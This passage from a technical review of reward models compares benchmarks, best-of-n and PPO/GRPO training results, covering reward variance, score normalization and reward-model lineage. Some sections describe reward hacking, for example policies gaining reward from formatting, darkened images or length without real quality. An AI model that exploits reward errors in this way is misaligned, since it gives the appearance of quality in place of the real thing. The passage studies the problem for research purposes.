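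The reward model also never scores an answer from the changed policy. If it badly overrates some kind of answer that the starting policy writes once in a thousand attempts, that kind of answer appears in only about 1.6% of groups of 16, so it can corrupt the choice for at most about 127 of the 8,000 prompts. In online reinforcement learning, the first few rewards would make such answers more common, the next batch would contain more of them, and the error would grow. Frick and colleagues call DPO off-policy for this reason (it learns from answers that an earlier policy wrote), and they suggest that their best-of-n measures may matter more to developers whose algorithms carry a higher risk of overoptimization.

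DPO on the chosen answers differs from best-of-n because it changes the model's weights. A trait that many chosen answers share, such as length, can carry over to new prompts and become more pronounced than it was in those answers. But this kind of test is much closer to selection from a fixed policy than to PPO, and its results can't settle how well a benchmark or best-of-n predicts online training.

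The effect varied across the nine reward models. The untrained policy scored 1178 on Arena's scale. Training with five of the reward models raised that score. The best of them, Athene-RM-70B, raised it to 1216, which means winning about 55% of votes against the untrained policy. Training with the other four produced scores between 1172 and 1176, a change within the margin of error. One of those four was Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, an Nvidia model with 340 billion parameters.

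The same post lists best-of-n results for the nine reward models on benchmark questions with checkable answers, using up to 32 samples from each of four other policies. The rank correlation between these results and the Arena scores is 0.41. With nine models, a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance. Athene-RM-70B came first on both lists, but InternLM2 20B was second under best-of-n and tied for seventh after DPO. Part of the disagreement must come from the tasks, since the best-of-n test counts correct answers and Arena voters choose the responses they like.

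Among the benchmark's measures, plain accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the Arena scores best. Giving more weight to each reward model's weakest category improved the prediction, with correlations up to 0.80. That fits the idea that training exposes a reward model's weak spots, but the team tried many combinations of measures and categories on nine reward models, so 0.80 is probably too high. The team also found that, among top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. RewardBench 2 shows a similar reversal when the flipped-label models are excluded.

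Frick and colleagues write that drawing 32 answers gives KL shifts very similar to PPO's. The formula gives 2.5 nats for n = 32, but a PPO run may well reach a much higher KL, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gains.

### RM-Bench

RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect small errors and whether attractive formatting affects their scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated most of the right and wrong answers, and each answer has a short version, a longer version, and a longer version with formatting. In the hardest comparisons, the wrong answer has the more attractive style.

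In one example about Schrödinger's cat, the imaginary cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about superposition, 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" wrongly substituted, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. Best-of-n would return the long wrong answer. If GRPO drew these three answers as a group, their advantages would be −0.65, −0.76 and +1.41, so the update would push the correct answer down almost as much as the short wrong one.

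Liu and colleagues tested reward models with best-of-n sampling on code (HumanEval) and mathematics (MATH), using Tulu 2 13B as the policy. On both, reward models with higher RM-Bench scores gave larger improvements over the policy's single most likely answer. They also ran PPO with four reward models, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different preference dataset. All four runs started from Tulu 2 13B and used the same PPO settings.

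Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, the PPO results correlated with RM-Bench at 0.55 (p = 0.07) and with the first RewardBench at 0.21 (p = 0.51). A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship. These p-values fit a sample of twelve points, presumably four reward models on three kinds of task. With only four points, a correlation of 0.55 would give p = 0.45. The twelve points are not independent, because one bad PPO run can lower all three of its scores. The evidence that RM-Bench predicts PPO results is therefore weaker than p = 0.07 suggests.

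In a second PPO check, reward models that did better on the hardest chat comparisons led to policies whose ratings depended less on length and formatting. This effect is plausible, but the evidence again comes from only four reward models. Liu and colleagues warn that their correlations may not hold with other base models, training algorithms or settings. Their checks also don't establish how closely best-of-n and PPO results agree.

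### Accuracy forecasts best-of-n better than PPO

Wen and colleagues asked whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each could serve as the gold reward model for the other nine, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs. The policy was also Llama 3 8B Instruct. Best-of-n chose among 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts, and they ran PPO without a KL penalty.

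Their measure of success is

(gold gain from optimizing against the proxy) / (gold gain from optimizing against the gold reward model itself)

The ratio is the gain from optimizing against the proxy reward model divided by the gain from optimizing against the gold reward model, so a negative ratio means that the proxy made the policy worse. The ratio's Spearman correlation with the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Wen and colleagues describe the relationship as weakly positive and stress that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

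They don't report how the best-of-n ratios correlate with the PPO ratios. If the two reported correlations cover the same 90 pairs, they limit the missing one to between −0.06 and 0.98.

Wen and colleagues ranked many answers to each prompt by gold score and measured reward models' accuracy on pairs from different parts of the ranking. Best-of-n results correlated with accuracy at telling middling answers from poor ones, and PPO results with accuracy at telling very good answers from middling ones. They explain that PPO moves further from the initial policy than best-of-n does, so more of its answers are near the top of the ranking, where the reward model has to be accurate.

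Accuracy on each of the five prompt categories also correlated less with PPO results than with best-of-n results. For mathematics prompts, the correlation was 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics and 0.15 with PPO results. One reason may be that PPO trains one set of weights on all the prompts together, so training on one category affects the others.

Reward model accuracy predicted the ranking of PPO policies better with a moderate KL penalty. The Spearman correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.50 with a coefficient of 0.01, 0.67 with 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.1. However, the policy trained with the most accurate reward model ranked lower as the penalty grew, so accuracy became less useful for picking the best reward model.

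Wen and colleagues report the PPO experiment with no penalty twice, with the same reward models, but the Spearman correlation is 0.61 in one place and 0.48 in the other. They don't explain the difference, which is almost as large as the gap between best-of-n (0.75) and PPO (0.61). That gap is therefore less certain than it looks, although the lower PPO figure would make it wider.

The ten reward models were also easier to rank than the ones developers usually compare, because flipping labels produces a wide range of quality. In another best-of-n test, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on different amounts of the same data. Accuracy predicted the results much less well for these models than for reward models of different sizes. They suggest that the models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy.

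The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used three reward models to pick the best of up to 405 answers per prompt. A Bradley-Terry reward model scored its own picks higher than the other two models scored theirs, but a separate gold reward model scored those picks the lowest. A developer who compared the models by their own scores would have chosen the worst of the three for training.

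Few of these projects measure how much a training result varies between runs. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025), which used both best-of-n with up to 32 answers and reinforcement learning, fixed the random seed at 1234 for every training run and the KL coefficient at 0.01 for every reward model. A fixed seed makes a run easier to repeat but gives no estimate of how much results vary between seeds. The effect of the KL coefficient depends on the scale of each reward model's scores, so using the same value for every model may not make the comparison fair.

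## Why can a reward model that picks answers well still train a policy badly?

A reward model that ranks answers correctly can still train a policy badly if it scores them so close together that the policy has very little to learn from. Best-of-n can't detect this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

### Two answers and a gap

Suppose a policy gives only two answers to a prompt, each half the time, and the reward model scores the better one higher by g. Best-of-16 returns the worse answer only if all 16 samples are that answer, so it returns the better one with probability 1 − 2^−16, or 99.998%, for any g above zero.

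For training, let a single number θ, the logit, set the probability of the better answer as p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The average reward is the worse answer's score plus p · g, so a small increase in θ raises the average reward at the rate

g · p · (1 − p)

At the start, when p is 1/2, this rate is g/4, so the policy moves a hundred times more slowly with a gap of 0.01 than with a gap of 1. If training follows this gradient in very small steps, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 13.3/g units of time, or about 13 units for the larger gap and 1,330 for the smaller one, even though the two reward models give identical best-of-16 results.

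### Accuracy and reward variance

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues extend this idea to language models with two definitions. A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs that it puts in the same order as the gold reward. Reward variance measures how far apart it scores the answers that a particular policy gives to a prompt:

Var(r) = average of (r(y) − mean score)² = ½ · average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

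where y and y′ are independent answers from the policy. In the two-answer example, the variance is g²/4, while the accuracy is 100% for every g above zero. Variance, in turn, doesn't depend on whether the higher-scoring answer is really the better one.

### What the theorems prove

Razin and colleagues assume that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. Their first theorem covers any language model that computes next-token probabilities with a softmax. Let V be the variance of the reward model's scores across the starting policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times V^(−1/3). This is true for both the gold reward and the reward model's score, because low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing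 quickly during training.

This is a lower bound on training time, so low variance guarantees slow training, but high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. The bound is also loose because its constant has 8L² in the denominator, where L is the maximum answer length. For 512 tokens, 8L² is about 2.1 million. The theorem shows how training time grows as variance falls, but developers can't use it to predict how long a run will take.

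Their other two theorems assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each answer to each prompt. These theorems give a stronger bound with V^(−1/2), which matches the two-answer example.

The second theorem compares a perfectly accurate reward model with a very inaccurate one. The accurate model's scores all fall within a narrow band, and training time grows without limit as the band narrows. The inaccurate model gives the top score to one good answer and can rank all the others in reverse. With 1,000 possible answers, the inaccurate model's accuracy is at most 0.2%, yet training on it raises the policy's gold reward quickly. Best-of-n would strongly favor the accurate model. If the policy writes the good answer 1% of the time, best-of-16 with the inaccurate model returns that answer 15% of the time and otherwise returns the worst of the 16 samples.

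The proof that the inaccurate model trains quickly requires a very weak KL penalty. Suppose the good answer starts with a probability of 1% and has a gold reward of 1, the rarest answer has a probability of one in a million, and the goal is to raise the average gold reward from −0.1 to 0. The penalty coefficient must then be below about 0.000003, compared with 0.05 in RewardBench 2. This limit is probably stricter than necessary, since even at 0.05 the tilted policy would write the good answer almost every time.

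The third theorem shows that a reward model can work well for one policy and give another a nearly flat objective, even if both start with the same average gold reward. Its proof uses reward models that give +1 to a single good answer and −1 to everything else. The reward variance is 0.36 for a policy that writes the good answer one time in ten, and 0.0004 for one that writes it one time in 10,000. Best-of-16 would find the good answer 81% of the time with the first policy and 0.16% of the time with the second, so it would reveal the problem, but only if the developer sampled from the policy they plan to train.

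### Experiments with controlled reward models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an openly available language model, after supervised fine-tuning. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward and trained five reward models on preferences it had labeled. They varied how many of the training prompts came with answers from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback.

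A sixth reward model, made by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, ranks every answer exactly as ArmoRM does but has low variance.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
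| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Policy training used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which scores each answer relative to the average of the other answers to the same prompt. Each run used two answers per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.05, with three runs per reward model.

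Training on the accurate, low-variance reward model raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the less accurate models raised the gold reward more than training directly on the gold reward did. The gap was larger in another experiment, where a 1-billion-parameter Pythia was fine-tuned with supervision on UltraFeedback. There, the variance was 0.317 for the gold reward and between 0.685 and 0.755 for the five trained reward models.

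In the table, ranking the five trained reward models by variance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so either could explain why some trained the policy faster. Only the artificial sixth model separates variance from accuracy.

Across the six reward models, variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the rise in gold reward after one epoch. The researchers repeated the experiment in four other settings and found a much lower correlation in each.

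| Setting | Variance and rise in the reward model's own score | Variance and rise in gold reward | Variance plus accuracy, and rise in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different score normalization | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

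Variance reliably predicts how fast the reward model's own score rises, but developers ultimately care about the gold reward. Variance and accuracy together predict the gold reward much better than variance alone, although none of these correlations is precise with only six reward models per setting.

### Public reward models, with RLOO and GRPO

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies against four publicly available reward models, first with RLOO and then, for three 1-billion-parameter policies, with GRPO. The table shows the GRPO results. "SFT" marks a policy they fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, and "Instruct" marks Meta's post-trained version.

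| Policy | Measure | RM-Gemma-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | Reward variance | 0.549 | 0.544 | 0.528 | 0.405 |
| | Rise in own score | 0.477 | 0.430 | 0.229 | 0.296 |
| | Rise in gold reward | 0.080 | 0.101 | 0.067 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | Reward variance | 0.644 | 0.600 | 0.562 | 0.500 |
| | Rise in own score | 1.028 | 0.796 | 0.522 | 0.514 |
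| | Rise in gold reward | 0.279 | 0.274 | 0.281 | 0.290 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | Reward variance | 0.336 | 0.299 | 0.323 | 0.261 |
| | Rise in own score | 0.498 | 0.336 | 0.283 | 0.230 |
| | Rise in gold reward | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.159 | 0.150 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and the largest rise in its own score, but training with it never gave the best gold reward. It was also the least accurate of the four reward models on every policy's answers. The Spearman correlation between variance and the rise in gold reward is −0.4, −0.8 and 0.0 for the three policies under GRPO, and −0.8, −0.4 and 0.0 under RLOO. With four reward models per policy, these values could easily be due to chance. Still, choosing the reward model with the highest variance would have been no better than guessing.

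The best reward model changed with the policy, as the third theorem suggests it can. Under RLOO, GRM-Gemma-2-2B was narrowly ahead for Pythia, RM-Tulu-V2-8B for the fine-tuned Llama, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for the Instruct model. Under GRPO, the results for the fine-tuned Llama are too close to identify the best one, since the standard deviations over three runs are as high as 0.029.

### Normalizing scores across a dataset

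A reward model's scale is partly arbitrary, so comparing raw variances would be unfair. Razin and colleagues had the starting policy write 10 answers to each of 500 prompts and computed the mean and standard deviation of all 5,000 scores. They then subtracted the mean from every score and divided the result by the standard deviation.

After this step, the variance over all 5,000 answers is 1. This total is the variance between answers to the same prompt plus the variance between prompts, so the variances in the first table are shares of the total. Differences between answers to the same prompt account for about 63% of the variance in the highest-variance reward model's scores, compared with about 26% for the gold reward. The policy can learn only from this part, because it doesn't choose its prompts.

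The rest of the spread is partly arbitrary too, since preference data doesn't determine the level of the scores for a prompt. A reward model whose score levels differ greatly between prompts will have a low normalized variance, even if it separates the answers to each prompt well.

Razin and colleagues therefore tried dividing by the square root of the average within-prompt variance. This gives every reward model the same average variance, so their first theorem no longer predicts a difference between them. The originally measured variance still had a correlation of 0.94 with the rise in the reward model's own score, which they take as a sign that their result doesn't depend on the normalization. But since the averages were now equal, average variance alone can't explain the differences in that experiment. The low-variance reward model still had scores a thousand times smaller on half of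 the prompts, so those prompts contributed almost nothing to training, whatever the overall scale.

Rescaling rewards equally across all prompts should matter less in practice than in the theory. Most developers, including this team, use the Adam optimizer, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. With Adam, multiplying every reward by 100 hardly changes the speed of training, though it weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. In the team's preliminary experiments, scaling up the rewards didn't change the trends. They warn that when the variance is low, noise can dominate gradient estimates from limited samples, and scaling amplifies that noise too.

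### Normalizing within each group

GRPO sets the scale separately for each prompt. In the two-answer example, let q be the share of a group's answers that are the better one. Without normalization, the update to the logit is g · q(1 − q). The group's standard deviation is g · √(q(1 − q)), and dividing by it leaves

√(q(1 − q))

This is about 0.5 at the start of training, whether the gap is 0.01 or 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with a group of only two answers, normalized GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores. Razin and colleagues report sampling two answers per prompt. If their GRPO runs also used the standard normalization, a reward model's variance couldn't have affected the size of the updates.

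The same holds approximately for larger groups and many possible answers. The policy gradient is the covariance between an answer's reward and the gradient of its log probability, so it is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that in large groups, GRPO follows the ordinary policy gradient divided by that standard deviation. For each prompt, this division removes the factor that slows training in the theory.

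GRPO's normalization undermines the team's main counterexample. Multiplying all the scores for a prompt by 0.001 leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. Under GRPO, the accurate, low-variance reward model should therefore train a policy just as the gold reward does, and the two also give identical best-of-n results. The team didn't check this, because it ran GRPO only with the four public reward models.

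*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes that normalization gives no useful signal when all the scores in a group are equal. GRPO therefore goes from no update to a full-sized one as soon as the scores differ, much as best-of-n goes from choosing at random to almost always choosing the higher-scoring answer.

The disadvantage is that GRPO gives full weight to differences that may be meaningless. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models a score as true quality plus noise. Suppose that each score in the two-answer example has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a gap of 1, quality accounts for 96% of the variance in the scores. With a gap of 0.01, it accounts for 0.25%, but GRPO gives both prompts equal weight. Best-of-16 would no longer look perfect either, because it would return the better answer only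 about 54% of the time with the smaller gap. So best-of-n fails to reveal a small gap only when the scores are nearly free of noise.

Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a learned reward model, with eight answers per prompt. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on a set of creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. It made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. The evidence is limited because they trained one model per method. Leaving out the division also makes the updates a different size, which could affect the results on its own. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, for right-or-wrong rewards, leaving out the division makes the advantages nearly three times smaller when one answer in a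 group of eight is correct.

Normalizing advantages within each group can destabilize a run. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains language models to recommend items, using the share of people who had named an item as the reward. If one list in a group of eight matched an item that one person out of 40 had named, and the other lists matched nothing, that list's advantage was as large as if all 40 had named the item. One run with this reward diverged, with its KL rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Scaling over the whole batch kept the policy improving. But scaling within groups worked better for a different model once the researchers also controlled the length of the lists, and they describe the extreme amplification as a worst case.

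Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found a similar problem in image generation. Their reward models gave nearly identical scores to images for the same prompt, and GRPO magnified the small differences. One reward model's scores kept rising as the images became unnaturally dark. The researchers replaced the scores with each image's win rate in pairwise comparisons within its group, which brings GRPO closer to best-of-n because only the order of the images counts. The change reduced the problem and raised the overall score on their benchmark by 5.84 percentage points.

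Ranking images by pairwise comparison instead of scoring them doesn't remove noise by itself. Four nearly identical images with win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as four images of very different quality would. The method works only if the pairwise judgments are more reliable than the scores. Wang and colleagues argue that they are, but they switched to a different reward model to make the comparisons, so the new model could also explain the improvement.

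### A lower score or only a later one?

The theorems about reward variance concern how long it takes to reach a given reward, not the highest reward the policy can reach. Without a KL penalty, the policy in the two-answer example eventually gives the better answer almost every time, however small the gap, so training long enough gives the same result with both reward models.

With a KL penalty, a small reward gap between two answers can lower the final score in PPO and RLOO as well as delay it, unless the developer weakens the penalty or rescales the rewards. If the two answers start out equally likely, the optimal policy favors the better one by odds of exp(g/λ) to one, where g is the reward gap and λ is the penalty coefficient. With λ = 0.05, a gap of 0.01 raises the better answer's probability only from 50% to 55%, and further training will not increase it. A gap of 1 raises it to almost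 100%. In GRPO, where the penalty is a separate term, normalization prevents the gap itself from having this effect.

Which reward model looks best can also depend on when the developer stops training, because a slow run can look like a bad one if it ends too early. The main experiments by Razin and colleagues lasted six epochs, or three passes over the prompts. Less accurate reward models with high variance were ahead early on, but the researchers found that with longer training, gold reward levels off sooner under such models and may then fall. The accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

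If slow training alone explained a poor result, the policy would still be improving when the run ended, and more steps or a higher learning rate would help. If the reward model were rewarding the wrong answers, more training would make the policy worse. Low variance in scores may have contributed to the poor results of the mismatched reward models in RewardBench 2, but the published table doesn't include the spread of their scores or show how each run progressed.

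## Does the reward model have to share the policy's lineage?

In RewardBench 2, each of the five mismatched reward models produced a worse policy than any of the nine matched ones. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the same line of models as the policy, because performance can otherwise drop sharply. Their runs support a narrower claim, because the five models differ from the policy in two separate ways and none comes from an unrelated family.

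### Two kinds of mismatch

Three of the five (models 13 to 15) start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They have the three highest best-of-16 scores of all 17 reward models, from 54.7 to 56.4, but their PPO scores, from 54.5 to 56.4, are only slightly above the starting policy's 54.1. Model 10, which shares the policy's lineage but learned from deliberately flipped preferences, also reached 56.4 under PPO, matching the best of these three.

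The other two (models 16 and 17) start from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy's own starting point, but were trained only on Skywork preferences. Policies trained against them with PPO reached 57.0 and 58.5, gains of 2.9 and 4.4 points over the starting policy, compared with an average gain of 6.0 points for the matched models.

Malik and colleagues write in a caption that the five mismatched models do well on the benchmark and under best-of-n but lag in PPO. That is true of the three Llama-based models. The two Skywork-only models do well on the benchmark, but their best-of-16 scores of 50.0 and 49.2 are lower than those of eight of the nine matched models. Their best-of-n results were therefore consistent with their weak PPO results.

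Some of the 17 reward models differ from each other in only one listed training setting, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing the group averages. Every reward model in the next table trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Where two models have identical settings, the table uses their average.

| Change to the reward model | Models compared | Change in best-of-16 | Change in PPO |
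|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct instead of Tulu SFT as the base, Tulu data | 15 against 4 and 7 | +1.4 | −3.5 |
| Llama Instruct instead of Tulu SFT as the base, both datasets | 13 and 14 against 2 | +2.3 | −5.3 |
| Skywork data instead of Tulu data, Tulu SFT as the base | 17 against 4 and 7 | −4.1 | −1.4 |

Changing the base model raised the best-of-n score but lowered the PPO score, so best-of-n gave the wrong forecast. Changing the preference data lowered both scores. Reward models with identical settings differed by 0.8 and 1.3 points under PPO, so the 1.4-point drop from the Skywork data may be mostly noise, but the drops from changing the base model are too large to explain that way.

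Malik and colleagues also trained reward models with both mismatches, using Llama Instruct as the base and only Skywork data. The best of these models scored 70.5 on the benchmark. None of the 17 PPO runs used any of them, so we don't know whether the losses from the two mismatches add together.

A matched reward model doesn't have to start from the same checkpoint as the policy. The policy starts from a supervised checkpoint, while models 1 and 3 start from Tulu 3 8B RL, which had gone through DPO and then reinforcement learning after that supervised stage. Their PPO scores of 59.8 and 59.9 are typical of the matched group.

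Malik and colleagues report that the gap remained when they lowered the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325, but they give no scores for that rerun. A weaker penalty would help if a reward model's scores were too close together to outweigh the penalty, but a 35% cut is small if the two reward models' scales differ several times over. If the policies were instead exploiting errors in the reward models, a stronger penalty would have been a more useful test, and the paper reports no such run.

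Malik and colleagues partly make up for this by reporting each run's best checkpoint, since Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts much like stopping early. A policy that improved a lot and then declined would still have a good score. Model 13's best result was only 0.4 points above its starting score, so any early improvement was either small or over before the first checkpoint.

### Llama Instruct and Tulu are close relatives

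Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their post-training, which Ai2 did for Tulu and Meta did for Instruct. These results are therefore not evidence that a reward model from one family can't train a policy from another, such as a Llama reward model and a Qwen policy.

Malik and colleagues trained reward models on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and the best of these scored 73.3 on the benchmark, above every 8-billion-parameter model they trained. They left the Qwen models out of the PPO runs because Qwen and Tulu have different tokenizers.

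One might expect unrelated reward models to do even worse than close relatives. The training runs that used them don't show this.

### Training with reward models from unrelated families

The largest set of such runs, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, uses four public reward models. Two build on Google's Gemma and two on Meta's Llama. The policies come from Llama 3.2 and EleutherAI's Pythia, so all four reward models are unrelated to the Pythia policies. The table shows the rise in gold reward under RLOO, in standard deviations of the starting policy's gold scores.

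| Policy | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.176 | 0.108 | 0.148 | 0.173 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.167 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.280 | 0.274 | 0.278 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.248 | 0.243 | 0.272 | 0.248 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.096 | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.091 |

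All 24 combinations raised the gold reward, including the 16 in which the reward model and the policy come from different families. The table also allows a rough test of whether a shared family helps. If it does, the Llama-based reward models should lead the Gemma-based ones by more on the Llama policies than on the Pythia policies. Their average lead is smaller on the Llama policies, at 0.011 compared with 0.025.

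The GRPO runs show a difference in the opposite direction. Relative to the Pythia result, the Llama-based reward models do about 0.020 better on the Llama policies. Repeated runs vary by about that much, so neither set shows a clear family effect.

These runs are a less demanding test than RewardBench 2. Training was a single pass over about 8,300 prompts with a very low learning rate, so the policies had little time to find errors in the reward models. The gold reward was ArmoRM, itself a learned reward model built on Llama 3. A policy that wrote more pleasing answers but got worse at mathematics could still have scored higher on ArmoRM, whereas the nine RewardBench 2 tasks would have shown the loss.

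The six reward models in *Personalized RewardBench*, all from different families than the policy, also had mixed results. InternLM2 reward models produced both the best and the worst trained policies, so knowing a reward model's family would not have helped a developer choose one.

Researchers also train policies against reward models from other families when they aren't studying lineage. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) ask whether policies already trained on other rewards can be used to predict the result of training on a new one. They used PPO to train copies of Qwen3-0.6B against ten public reward models from different groups and the five smaller members of the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The Skywork family includes reward models built on Llama and on Qwen3, so runs like these could help separate the effect of the base model from the effect of the preference data.

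There is little direct evidence on this question. A proper test would train reward models from several families on the same preference data, use each one to train policies from every family, and grade the policies on tasks with checkable answers. No such experiment appears to have been published. Existing runs show that an unrelated reward model can improve a policy, but not how much difference a related one would have made.

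### Do reward models favor their relatives' answers?

Malik and colleagues tested one possible cause, that reward models rank answers from their own model family higher. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had their reward models rank the eight answers to each prompt. Every reward model ranked the same answers, so if Tulu-based reward models rank Tulu's answers higher than Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models do, the difference must come from the reward models and not from the quality of the answers.

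It did, and the Llama-based and Qwen-based groups also favored their own relatives' answers. Malik and colleagues call this preference slight but statistically significant, and it remained when they separated the reward models by preference data. Training on the Tulu preferences also raised the rank of Tulu's answers, which makes sense because that dataset includes answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT.

Best-of-n could hardly reveal a preference of this kind, since all 16 answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT. In reinforcement learning the policy can move toward another model's way of writing. One can work out what would happen if the preference were the only flaw. Let π_T be the Tulu policy and π_L be Llama Instruct. Using the tilted policy formula in reverse, training with a KL penalty λ would turn the first model into the second if the reward were

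r(y) = λ · log( π_L(y) / π_T(y) ) + constant

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use this idea to treat the difference between any two language models as a reward model. Suppose a Llama-based reward model's score is the true quality q(y) plus a fraction a of this reward. The optimal policy is then proportional to

π_T(y)^(1−a) · π_L(y)^a · exp( q(y)/λ )

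The policy drifts toward Llama Instruct by an amount that depends on a. If the reward model's base were the policy itself, the two distributions would be equal and this drift would be zero.

A small stylistic bias in the reward model can change the tilted policy much more than it changes best-of-n. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points to any answer in the style of its own base model, and scores are otherwise normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of the starting policy's answers have that style, best-of-16 returns an answer in that style about 12% of the time. The tilted policy with λ = 0.05 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, and produces that style 45% of the time. If 90% of the starting policy's answers already had the style, as they might with a matched reward model, tilting would raise the share only to 98.5%. A real RL run may stop well short of the tilted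 policy's figures.

A slight preference could therefore have a large effect in training, but not obviously a harmful one. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is the stronger model, one of those that Malik and colleagues found too accurate to supply the best-of-n answers. A policy that came to answer like Llama Instruct should have improved on many of the tasks. The preference would explain the poor PPO scores only if the policy picked up features that raise the reward model's score, such as phrasing or layout, without the ability behind them. One could look for this by checking whether Llama Instruct assigns a rising probability to the policy's answers during training, but Malik and colleagues don't report such a measurement.

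### Biases from pretraining

Christian and colleagues looked for biases that reward models inherit from their base models. They gave ten leading reward models, built on either Llama or Gemma, 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score single-word answers. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based ones did, while the reverse was true of words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap between the groups in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43.

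The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to these words, both before and after post-training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two base models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. They call it "surprisingly durable." This shows that preference training doesn't remove everything a reward model inherits from its base model.

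But this doesn't explain the results in RewardBench 2. Llama Instruct and Tulu share their pretraining, so they should share any biases that come from it. If those biases were the cause, we would expect larger problems between Llama and Gemma than between Llama Instruct and Tulu. The RLOO and GRPO runs show no clear sign of that, although ArmoRM's scores and a test of school mathematics would reveal little about a preference for "freedom" over "love".

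Post-training is the more likely cause of the gap between closely related models, and it also affects the reward models built on them. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data from four stages of the Tulu line. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B's base model averaged 64.9 on the benchmark, and those built on Tulu's SFT, DPO and RL stages averaged 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7. One built on Llama Instruct averaged 72.8. Between Tulu's SFT and RL stages, factuality rose from 73.3 to 76.4 and safety fell from 89.8 to 86.4, in line with changes in the language models themselves. A reward model built on Llama Instruct therefore probably has more knowledge than one built on Tulu SFT, which would explain its high best-of-n scores but not why that knowledge helped so little in PPO.

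### Unfamiliar answers

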